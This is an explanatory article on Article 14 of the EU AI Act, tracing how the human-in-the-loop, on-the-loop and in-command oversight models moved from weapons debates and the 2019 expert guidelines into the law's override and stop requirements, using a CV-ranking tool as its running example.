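# Human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

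## Article 14, the people it binds and its state in 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires anyone who builds a "high-risk" AI system for the European market to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The rule became law in 2024 and will start to apply in December 2027. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, but it does not specify what form human oversight should take or, in general, how closely the overseer must be involved in each decision.

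Suppose an employer gets four hundred applications for one post, and software scores each CV against the job description and puts the best five at the top of a list. A recruiter might read the files and choose whom to invite, using the ranking as advice. Or the software might send the invitations and refusals itself while the recruiter monitors it, either with a button that holds back a refusal or with only a view of what is happening. Can a person who only monitors a running system do what Article 14 requires, which includes overriding the system's outputs and interrupting it?

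The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) opens its list of practical examples of high-risk recruitment systems with a program that turns CVs and past hiring data into scores, "top 5" lists and labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations. The Commission still classifies the program as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision and could push down or exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

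### Which systems are high-risk

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. The general part of the European Commission's draft sets out the two ways a system can become high-risk.

One way runs through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that falls under the EU legislation in Annex I of the Act, and if that legislation requires a third party to assess the product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an instance that the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives. The other way, under Article 6(2), runs through a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

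- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the uses that Annex III names count. Recruitment is one of them, so the ranking tool is high-risk under this second route.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class merely by adding a person to the process. For Annex III, the system's intended use is "the only relevant determinant" of its class, and a person's involvement does not change that use. Article 6(3) exempts systems that fall under a listed use but pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider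 claim this exemption, but only as evidence of how modest the system's task is. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

In the European Commission's recruitment examples, a program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already fixed is exempt, but one that works out the required qualifications from a rough description of the post is high-risk. A program that also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates is high-risk too. Its evaluation does not have to decide who gets the job, only to appreciably influence the decision, as a shortlist does.

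The recruiter who reads every file and the recruiter who watches refusals go out are therefore both working with a high-risk system, and Article 14 has to fit both. If the Commission had let human involvement lower a system's risk class, closely supervised tools would have fallen outside the article, which would then have applied mainly to systems that run with little human attention.

### Who has to do what

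The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. Under Article 3(4), as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the example, the software house is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

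The recruiter has a third role, as the overseer. An overseer is a natural person whom the deployer has assigned to oversee the system. Article 14 obliges others to enable the overseer to act, but places no duty on the overseer. A "duty to override", for example, is therefore shorthand for a duty to make overriding possible.

Most of that burden falls on the provider, who has to work out what oversight the system needs. Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, and the provider may use either or both. Before the system goes on the market, the provider can build measures into it, where technically feasible, or identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out.

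Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". As the deployer, the employer remains free to organise its own staff and resources to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation according to them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Because the tool helps to make decisions about people, the employer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

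Each half of this arrangement depends on the other. If the software house's tool doesn't let a recruiter change a ranking or hold back a refusal, training cannot fix that. Even a well-made override control is of little use if the employer expects recruiters to leave the ranking alone, which is presumably why Article 26(2) requires "authority" as well as "competence" and "training".

Under Article 25(1), a deployer can also take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This could happen to an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants when the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded such uses. The employer would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

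### What the article contains

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article in its consolidated version of 27 July 2026. It has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the help of suitable human-machine interface tools. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used for its intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 sets out the two types of measure and requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use.

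Paragraph 4 is the longest. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- **(a)** understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies;
- **(b)** remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
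- **(c)** interpret the system's output correctly;
- **(d)** decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- **(e)** intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 concerns only remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

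These paragraphs do not use the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", although an expert group set up by the Commission had given those names to three forms of oversight in 2019. The article describes abilities and leaves the form of supervision open. Settling the recruiter's case therefore means taking each ability in turn and asking what a person at a screen would need in order to have it.

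### When it applies, and to what

As of December 2026, Article 14 is in force but binds nobody yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the first of those dates and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

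The main reason was that the supporting material was late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. By October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, was out and the rest were still in development. Many national authorities were also late.

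The Omnibus makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. None alters the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but several affect which systems the two articles will cover.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A ranking tool first sold in 2027 could therefore still be sold to new buyers in 2029 without meeting Article 14, provided its design had stayed the same. It is hard to guess how many tools this will exempt, since software rarely stays the same for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such final date.

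The AI Act applies directly to AI in regulated products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements for these products, including those of Article 14, if the product's own legislation already protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

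Section B contains the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles, civil aviation, railways and ships' equipment. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in these products from most of the Act, including Article 14. The legislators expect vehicle law and the other sectoral laws to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Carmakers will therefore face requirements like those of Article 14 only if future vehicle rules include them. Much of what researchers know about people who supervise automation comes from driving. Those studies can show how well a person watches a machine and steps in, which is relevant to any system under Article 14, but the article does not directly govern the cars in them. Article 14 does apply to AI used as a safety component in road traffic management, which is an Annex III use.

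The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but machinery is still tied more closely to the AI Act than cars are. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation should therefore end up subjecting a factory robot to rules close to Article 14.

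The European Commission had not yet issued guidance on what the five abilities mean in practice when it published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The draft covers only classification, and in it the Commission announced that separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems would follow. The Act had required the Commission from the start to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. Two months after the draft, the Omnibus extended that task to Article 26 without setting a date for it. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the consultation on the classification guidelines ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, so the passages on human involvement may still change. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

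## The three models in the 2019 guidelines and their path into the law

The Commission has not yet explained the five abilities in Article 14(4), and lawyers and consultants who write about human oversight often rely instead on the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, in which a person can be "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". Engineers and arms-control campaigners had used the first two terms for years before that, and by "on the loop" they usually meant that the person could intervene. The 2019 definition leaves it unclear whether the person can, so the guidelines are of limited help in deciding how much control a recruiter monitoring an AI system needs.

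### Where the names come from

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" is a control loop. A heating system measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the boiler on or off and measures again. Someone who reads the thermometer and works the boiler by hand is in the loop. Someone who sets a thermostat and checks it occasionally has left the loop to the machine, but can still change the setting. Engineers call this second arrangement "supervisory control". Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did much to establish the term, listed five jobs for the supervisor: planning the task, teaching the machine to do it, monitoring, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience.

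The term later entered the debate about autonomous weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey used it in the title of a 2016 book chapter, *Staying in the loop*, which discusses "human supervisory control of weapons". Human Rights Watch had already classified weapons by the human's role in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In its classification, an in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator "who can override the robots' actions". An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction.

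Under these definitions, the override distinguishes a weapon with a person on the loop from one that nobody controls. Human Rights Watch still counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if "the supervision is so limited" that the weapon is effectively out of anyone's control. One of its examples, the American gun system C-RAM, comes close to this. C-RAM shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to the military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quoted, people take part in C-RAM's decisions mainly when they program it. While it runs, the operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it.

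Not everyone who used "on the loop" specified that the person could override the system. In a passage that Human Rights Watch also quoted, the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which it explained as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", but it did not specify there whether the person monitoring could stop a decision. Human Rights Watch also discussed Mantis, a German system for defending military bases, with detection and firing processes "which the operator only has to monitor". Its sources did not make clear whether the operator could also override the system.

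Three years later Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, of the Washington think tank CNAS, tried to clarify the terms in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). In common usage, they wrote, a machine with a person in the loop performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. A machine with a person on the loop carries on by itself while the person monitors it, "with the ability to intervene if the machine fails or malfunctions". If people cannot intervene, they are out of the loop. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) also distinguished in the loop from on the loop by whether the machine waits for the person.

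Under this scheme, a recruiter is on the loop if they can hold back a refusal before the software sends it, and out of the loop if they can only see refusals go out, however attentively they watch.

Scharre and Horowitz made two other points that apply to civilian systems. They thought it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without saying which task it performs autonomously. The ranking tool, for example, could have a recruiter in the loop to approve invitations but nobody in the loop for refusals. They also explained that armies accept supervision without approval of each shot when attacks leave too little time for a person to respond. At least 30 countries had defensive systems with modes in which a person only supervises.

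"In command" came by a different route, through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. The EESC adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* on 31 May 2017. In the press release about it, the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command approach". Muller meant this to cover not only technical control but also deciding "if, when and how" to use AI in daily life, including which tasks to hand over and whether to let machines make medical decisions. This kind of command belongs to a society or an organisation at least as much as to an individual operator.

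The EESC kept the phrase, but its meaning varied. In its January 2019 position paper, the EESC (2019) wanted an approach in which "people retain control over these machines at all times", which sounds closer to operating a machine than to deciding whether to have one. Muller had used the phrase differently in June 2018. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reported that Muller wanted people to make high-risk decisions themselves, perhaps with a machine's help. In other cases a machine could decide, provided that a person could explain its reasons, and only this second arrangement required a human "in command".

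There was some contact between the two vocabularies. The EESC (2017) supported the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons, so its members knew the campaign, in which "on the loop" meant that people had an override. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) had also written, in the companion paper *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, that people must remain in control of deciding "whether and how" to use autonomous weapons. That is close to Muller's "if, when and how", but the phrase is ordinary enough that they could have chosen it independently.

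### The expert group's draft

The Commission announced in March 2018 that it would set up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter, the EESC said the plan took up requests from its own 2017 opinion, including one for a European ethical code for AI. Muller became a member of the group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its coordinator, Nathalie Smuha, explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group was independent, started in June 2018 and had to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations.

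The High-Level Expert Group on AI published a first version of the guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, for comment in December 2018. Its passage on human oversight, headed "Governance of AI Autonomy", does not use the names of the three models. It calls for more or earlier human intervention the more a system affects people, and for more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system has.

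The draft did, however, state that under good governance, someone who uses an AI system, particularly at work or to make decisions, may "deviate from a path or decision" that the system has chosen or recommended. The group did not tie this freedom to any model or kind of supervision. A recruiter who reads every file and one who monitors a running tool would both have been free to depart from the tool's ranking.

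The list of questions at the end of the draft, which organisations could use to check their own systems, also included two about whether they had planned a "stop button", one for systems that learn by themselves and one for systems that take decisions autonomously. Elsewhere, the High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended a mechanism for fail-safe shutdown, from which a system could later resume. The group had therefore raised the ideas that became "override" and "interrupt" in Article 14 before it published any definition of the three models.

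### The definitions of April 2019

The group received more than 500 comments on its draft and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. They are available on the Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). On the same day, the Commission endorsed the group's seven key requirements in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which repeats the three definitions almost word for word in a footnote. Both documents state that oversight may be achieved through mechanisms "such as" these three models, which leaves room for others.

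The guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, where a cycle is one pass from input to output, such as scoring one application. The group added that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The definition is looser than the usual engineering sense, in which nothing takes effect until a person has contributed. A recruiter who could hold back any refusal, but never had to, would have the *capability* to intervene in every cycle. This recruiter would be in the loop under the guidelines but on the loop under Scharre and Horowitz's definitions.

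The European Commission dropped the words "capability for" when it copied the definition, so its footnote refers to "the human intervention in every decision cycle". Read literally, this means a person must act in every cycle. The change may well have been an editing accident, but it fits better with the group's remark that this kind of oversight is often undesirable. Making a person act on every output of a fast system obviously can be undesirable, while it is hard to see why the mere ability to step in would so often be.

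Of the three definitions, the one for human-on-the-loop is the ambiguous one. It describes a capability for intervention by humans "during the design cycle of the system and monitoring the system's operation". This could mean that humans can intervene only during the design cycle and then monitor the system's operation, or that they can also intervene while monitoring it.

On one reading, people intervene in the system's design but only monitor its operation. Before the tool goes live, the recruiter could tell the software house that the tool marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. Once it was running, the recruiter would watch it and perhaps report faults for the next version, but would have no power over a refusal about to go out that day.

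On the other reading, people can intervene both during the design cycle and while they monitor the system. The recruiter could then complain about the design and also block today's refusal. This matches what Human Rights Watch and Scharre and Horowitz meant by a person on the loop, but adds a role in design.

The first reading is more grammatical. The second requires carrying "during" over to the last part of the sentence, which produces "intervention during monitoring the system's operation", and that is poor English. If the group had meant this, it would more naturally have written "while monitoring". The first reading also makes some sense of the scheme as a whole, because if "in the loop" already covers everyone who *can* intervene in each decision, "on the loop" is left to cover people who cannot.

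The history of the phrase supports the other reading. The group adopted a phrase whose best-known definitions included the power to intervene, and nothing in its text indicates that it meant to remove that power. Later readers have also understood the phrase to include intervention. datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide whose definitions it describes as "inspired by EU", places human intervention during the design "and while the AI system operates", which removes the ambiguity by adding words the group did not write. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the group compressed two ideas into one sentence and did not notice how this affected the verb. Its wording somewhat favours the reading that the human only watches, but it probably meant that the human could also intervene.

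The guidelines define human-in-command as the capability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to choose "when and how to use the system in any particular situation". That can mean deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, establishing how much discretion people have while it is in use, or ensuring that people can override its decisions.

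The in-command definition is the only one of the three that mentions overriding. The draft had presented overriding as part of good governance for anyone using an AI system, but in the final text it became something that in-command oversight "can include". Whoever is in command ensures that the ability to override exists, which might mean having it themselves or arranging for the recruiter to have it. The on-the-loop definition includes no express power over any single decision. Someone who relied on these definitions alone could conclude that overriding is a job for management and that staff are there to monitor.

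Alongside the models, the group kept the draft's sliding scale but changed its basis. The December draft called for more testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increased, whereas the April guidelines called for them as human oversight decreased. The group evidently accepted that some systems would run with little human supervision and wanted other safeguards to compensate.

### The checklist and the stop button

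The group had attached a trial version of its checklist to the April guidelines, and organisations tested it from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The checklist had become more specific about stopping an operation. Its questions covered whether the organisation had ensured a stop button or a procedure to abort safely where needed, and whether this would abort the process entirely, abort it in part or hand control to a person.

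That follow-up is more precise than anything in the three definitions, none of which mentions halting a running system. The closest is the in-command option of deciding not to use a system "in a particular situation", but a person can make that decision before the system starts. The checklist applied the stop procedure to any system that needed one, whichever of the three models its operator had chosen. The EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), the committee's response to the Commission's paper, asked for training so that workers can stop machines in an emergency.

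The final checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020. It is a self-assessment tool with no legal force. Organisations state whether a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversees their system, and they can choose more than one. This is useful because the models can apply together, rather than as successive levels of oversight. For example, an employer can decide whether to use a ranking tool at all and also have a recruiter monitor it. ALTAI also includes a question about whether these people have had specific training in oversight, and it keeps the question about a stop button or safe abort procedure. But it repeats the ambiguous definition of on the loop unchanged, even after five months of trials and interviews.

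Others changed the definitions by accident. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, attributes to the expert group the view that human in the loop "involves human intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle", but the group had written "decision cycle". A lifecycle runs from the first design to the system's retirement and may last for years, while a ranking tool's decision cycle may take less than a second. A company that invites five of 400 applicants for a post could involve people in the design, testing, installation and yearly review of its software and still let the software refuse the other 395 without anyone looking at them. Under Out-Law's wording, those people would be in the loop, but under the group's they would not be unless someone could also intervene in each refusal.

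### From the White Paper to the proposal

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, its first outline of binding rules. The European Commission has since described the paper as "largely inspired by AI HLEG's work", AI HLEG being the expert group. Yet the White Paper's passage on human oversight does not set out the three models. It gives four forms that oversight could take, as a list of examples and with an illustration for each:

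- An output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. Only a person, for example, may reject an application for social security benefits.
- An output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards, as when software turns down an application for a credit card.
- A person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in real time and deactivate it. The example is a driverless car with a stop button or stop procedure.
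- Designers place operational constraints on the system in advance. A driverless car might have to stop when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

Prior validation in the White Paper is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, whereas the 2019 guidelines referred more loosely to a "capability" for human intervention. Later review has no counterpart among the three models. The White Paper splits human-on-the-loop into two separate forms of oversight, work on the design and monitoring. Monitoring expressly includes intervention and deactivation, so no form of oversight in the White Paper consists only of watching.

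When the Commission turned from ethics to law, its White Paper described monitoring together with controls. This doesn't prove what the expert group had meant a year earlier, because the White Paper is the Commission's text and its list was open-ended. The recruiter with a button fits the White Paper's description of monitoring if the button works before a refusal goes out. The recruiter who can only watch the screen fits none of the four descriptions listed, unless someone reviews the refusals later.

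The Commission received more than 1,200 contributions to its consultation on the White Paper. On 21 April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which included the first version of Article 14. That version already contained most of what is now in the article, including the two types of measure and the five abilities in the same order. It listed what an overseer must be able to do instead of describing oversight arrangements, and it included neither the four forms nor any other list of models.

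The Commission's draft clearly kept some parts of the White Paper. It extended the "stop" button from driverless cars to every high-risk system, subject to what was appropriate in the circumstances. The Commission moved the design constraints into a recital, where it wrote of "in-built operational constraints" that the system itself cannot override. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They help to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

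The Commission's proposal required prior human validation of outputs only for remote biometric identification, through a two-person check. For all other high-risk systems, it instead listed the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output.

### What the Council and Parliament changed

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. Both changed the abilities listed in Article 14 and the people who were to have them, but neither added the names of the three models.

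The Council changed the opening of paragraph 4, which in the Commission's version required oversight measures to enable people to do the five things. The Council instead required the provider to supply a system that let people do them, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". This focused the requirement more on the product and gave providers more room to argue about how much they had to do. The Council also required the two people who check a biometric match to do so separately, and added the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

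Parliament was more concerned with whether oversight would work. It wanted oversight to take account of a system's specific risks, level of automation and context, an idea kept in paragraph 3. It also wanted the two people who check a match to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission's text required that a person be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure. Parliament added that the procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

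It also proposed an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance, judged by the state of the art. The final 2024 text includes the safe state but not the exception. A provider therefore cannot cite an express exemption from the stop function on the ground that the system performs better without interference, though it could still base an argument on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate".

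The negotiators also weakened the requirement on understanding. The 2021 proposal required overseers to be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the Act requires them to be able to "properly understand" the "relevant" ones. The earlier wording would have been hard to satisfy for systems that even their makers do not fully understand. The core of the ability in point (d) did not change during the three years of negotiation.

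### The two recitals

Two recitals in the final Act bear on this history. Recital 27 names the expert group's guidelines and lists their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal portal In Principle, quotes the recital's definition of the first principle, human agency and oversight, which means that people develop and use AI systems "as a tool that serves people" and that the systems work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

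Recital 27 is less informative than what the expert group wrote. It omits the terms in the loop, on the loop and in command, and it doesn't mention overriding. Its phrase about a tool doesn't come from the group's definition of oversight either. The Commission's policy paper of April 2019 has a close match at the start, where it calls AI "a tool that has to serve people". In 2023 Parliament used the recital's wording in an article of general principles that it wanted to add to the Act. The article was dropped, but its language moved into the recital. So even where the legislators credited the expert group by name, the wording probably came by way of other texts.

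Recital 73 explains Article 14. It keeps the constraints that a system cannot override and adds that the system must be "responsive to the human operator". It also calls for mechanisms, absent from the 2021 proposal, that guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene", or stop the system if it does not perform as intended. Deciding whether to intervene implies that the process continues if the overseer does nothing, so this passage seems to have been written for someone who monitors the system. It also presupposes that this person can act.

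Muller had used the same words in 2017 to argue that people should be in command of "if, when and how" society uses AI. In recital 73 they describe a much narrower choice, which one overseer watching one system makes about the next few seconds or files.

### In command and Article 14(4)(d)

Of the three definitions from 2019, human-in-command is the most clearly reflected in Article 14. It resembles Article 14(4)(d) closely enough to compare the two phrase by phrase.

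| Human-in-command, 2019 | Article 14(4)(d), 2024 |
|---|---|
| decide when and how to use the system "in any particular situation" | decide "in any particular situation" |
| "the decision not to use an AI system" | "not to use the high-risk AI system" |
| "override a decision made by the system" | "disregard, override or reverse the output" |
| establish levels of human discretion during use | no counterpart |
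| oversee the system's overall activity and its wider effects on society | no counterpart |

The 2019 definition of human-in-command and Article 14(4)(d) both mention non-use and then override, and both use the words "in any particular situation". The definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop have no such parallel in point (d). The 2019 guidelines and point (a) both mention monitoring the system's operation, but "monitor" is a common word, and the 2019 phrase about the design cycle does not appear in Article 14.

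The shared phrase and the shared order make it likely that point (d) borrows directly from the definition of in command, particularly because the Commission had itself reprinted that definition in 2019, but they do not prove it. There is good evidence that the Act in general draws on the guidelines. In the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, the Commission stated that its requirements for high-risk systems derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. Recital 27 also supports the link. But the Commission was describing the requirements as a set, which does not establish that whoever drafted point (d) used the definition. Some of point (d)'s content was also available elsewhere. The group's own 2018 draft had let users deviate from a system's decision, and weapons experts had treated override as the mark of a person on the loop since at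 least 2012.

The stop function in point (e) has a longer and clearer history than point (d), running from the questions in the 2018 draft through the two checklists and the White Paper to the proposal. It was never part of human-in-command or either of the other models. Even if the drafters borrowed point (d) from the in-command definition, paragraph 4 as a whole does not translate that model into law.

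The Act also reassigned the powers it borrowed from the 2019 guidelines. The guidelines' definition of human-in-command did not say who was in command, but its concern with a system's economic and social effects suggests a manager, a board or a public authority. Article 14(4) gives the decision not to use the system, and the ability to override it, to the natural persons assigned to oversee it, which for the ranking tool means the recruiter. The guidelines put monitoring and overriding under separate definitions, but the Act requires the provider to make both possible for the same person, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

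## How to tell a person in the loop from a person on the loop

To work out what kind of oversight each ability in Article 14(4) presupposes, we need definitions that clearly classify any particular recruiter's role, and the 2019 wording does not provide them. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would abandon the loop metaphor for decision systems altogether. In a robot, information runs from the sensors to a controller and instructions run back, so a person can literally be in the loop. When software refuses a job applicant, nothing normally runs back. The everyday meaning of the phrase adds to the confusion. Someone kept "in the loop" by colleagues receives information but usually doesn't have to act on it, so even a recruiter who can only watch refusals go out is in the loop in that sense.

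Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, agree that the metaphor obscures more than it reveals, but they keep the two names and redefine them by cause and effect. Their test is what happens to the output if the person does nothing.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux's two definitions apply to a system in use, and both are relative to a "decision process", P. A human H is in the loop exactly when "no causal chain manifestation of P can effectively generate a decision output" unless H contributes, and this is why H has that role. A causal chain manifestation is one way the process can run from input to output. So however the process runs, it cannot effectively produce a decision without this person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate.

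The definition of a human on the loop has two conditions, which again must be the reason why H has the role. First, "all default causal chain manifestations of P effectively generate a decision output", meaning that the process P produces an output if nobody outside it intervenes. Second, there must be a possible run in which H intervenes and "prevents, modifies, or overrides what would otherwise be the decision output", or does the same to P itself. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. "Decision" here means any output, including a score or a ranking.

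A recruiter who reads every file and decides whom to invite is in the loop. One who monitors the tool and can hold back a refusal is on the loop. A recruiter who can only watch the screen is neither, because refusals go out by default and the recruiter cannot change anything. ForHumanity's glossary entry *Human-on-the-loop* could still include this third recruiter. It requires that the system can finish "without the need for human intervention", but it asks only for "supervision and/or control", so supervision without any control would be enough.

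Other definitions go by how active the person is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people in the loop as "actively integrated" into the system's operation and people on the loop as supervisors who step in only when necessary. Activity often goes together with causal role, but not always. A recruiter who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a morning without opening a file is hardly active, yet no refusal goes out without the click. A colleague who studies a running tool all morning and blocks every third refusal is working much harder, but refusals still go out unless the colleague intervenes.

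The second recruiter is on the loop because the other two thirds of the refusals needed no action from anyone to go out. The recruiter can easily be mistaken for a person in the loop, because each refusal they blocked would have gone out without them. Baum and Laux accept that an intervention makes the person causally necessary for that particular outcome.

### Levels 5 and 6

Engineers had a more detailed way of describing human involvement long before this test. In 2000 Sheridan and two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, published a widely used version of a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, in the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human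 a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the recruiter does nothing. If the recruiter is called away for the afternoon, the refusals wait at level 5 but go out at level 6, because they no longer need approval and are sent unless the recruiter stops them. The scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has, so it records this change as a small increase in that authority, one step among nine.

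There is another break at level 7. From that level up, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, so the person can no longer veto the action. For a recruiter at a screen, this break matters at least as much as the previous one.

Many people who work with automation prefer to treat it as a matter of degree. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary described the old dispute about keeping pilots and air traffic controllers "in the loop" as a debate about which level of automation to use, rather than a binary choice. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 58 publications related to the AI Act, also treats automation as a spectrum, with "in the loop" and "on the loop" as two dimensions of it.

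They are right that much of this is a matter of degree. A veto window can last ten seconds or two days, and that difference may decide whether anyone ever uses the veto. The causal test misses it, because the recruiter is a switch in both cases. Baum and Laux present their test as a complement to such scales. Still, whether an output needs a person at all is a yes-or-no question, and a level number can hide the answer.

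Aviation had terms for this distinction by the early 1990s. Under "management by consent", automation needed the pilot's agreement before it began a new phase of flight. The Airbus A320, for example, would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under "management by exception", automation went ahead unless the pilot objected. Wilson and colleagues dislike the language of loops, but they think designers should ask much the same question, which is whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. They see this as only one part of a much larger design problem, which also includes what information the person has and how the tasks overlap.

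### Three timings

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of involvement on the loop by when the person can act.

*Synchronous* involvement is the familiar kind. The recruiter watches the tool as it works and can step in before a refusal goes out.

*Asynchronous* involvement comes later. The recruiter reviews the week's log, notices that the tool has marked down applicants who took time off to raise children, and has someone adjust its settings or retrain it, which helps next week's applicants.

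In *anticipatory* involvement, the person sets limits beforehand. The employer might forbid the tool to refuse anyone with a relevant professional qualification, and then let it run without watching. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design work by requiring that the person set the limits for a live process and its particular setting, and be able to revise them in response to how the system behaves. A choice that nobody can revise during the system's life is part of its design.

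Only synchronous involvement can change the output at hand. An asynchronous reviewer arrives after the decision, and an anticipatory one finishes before the application comes in, so both can act only on the process that produces decisions. Because the definition includes the words "or P itself", people can count as on the loop even if they have no power over today's refusals.

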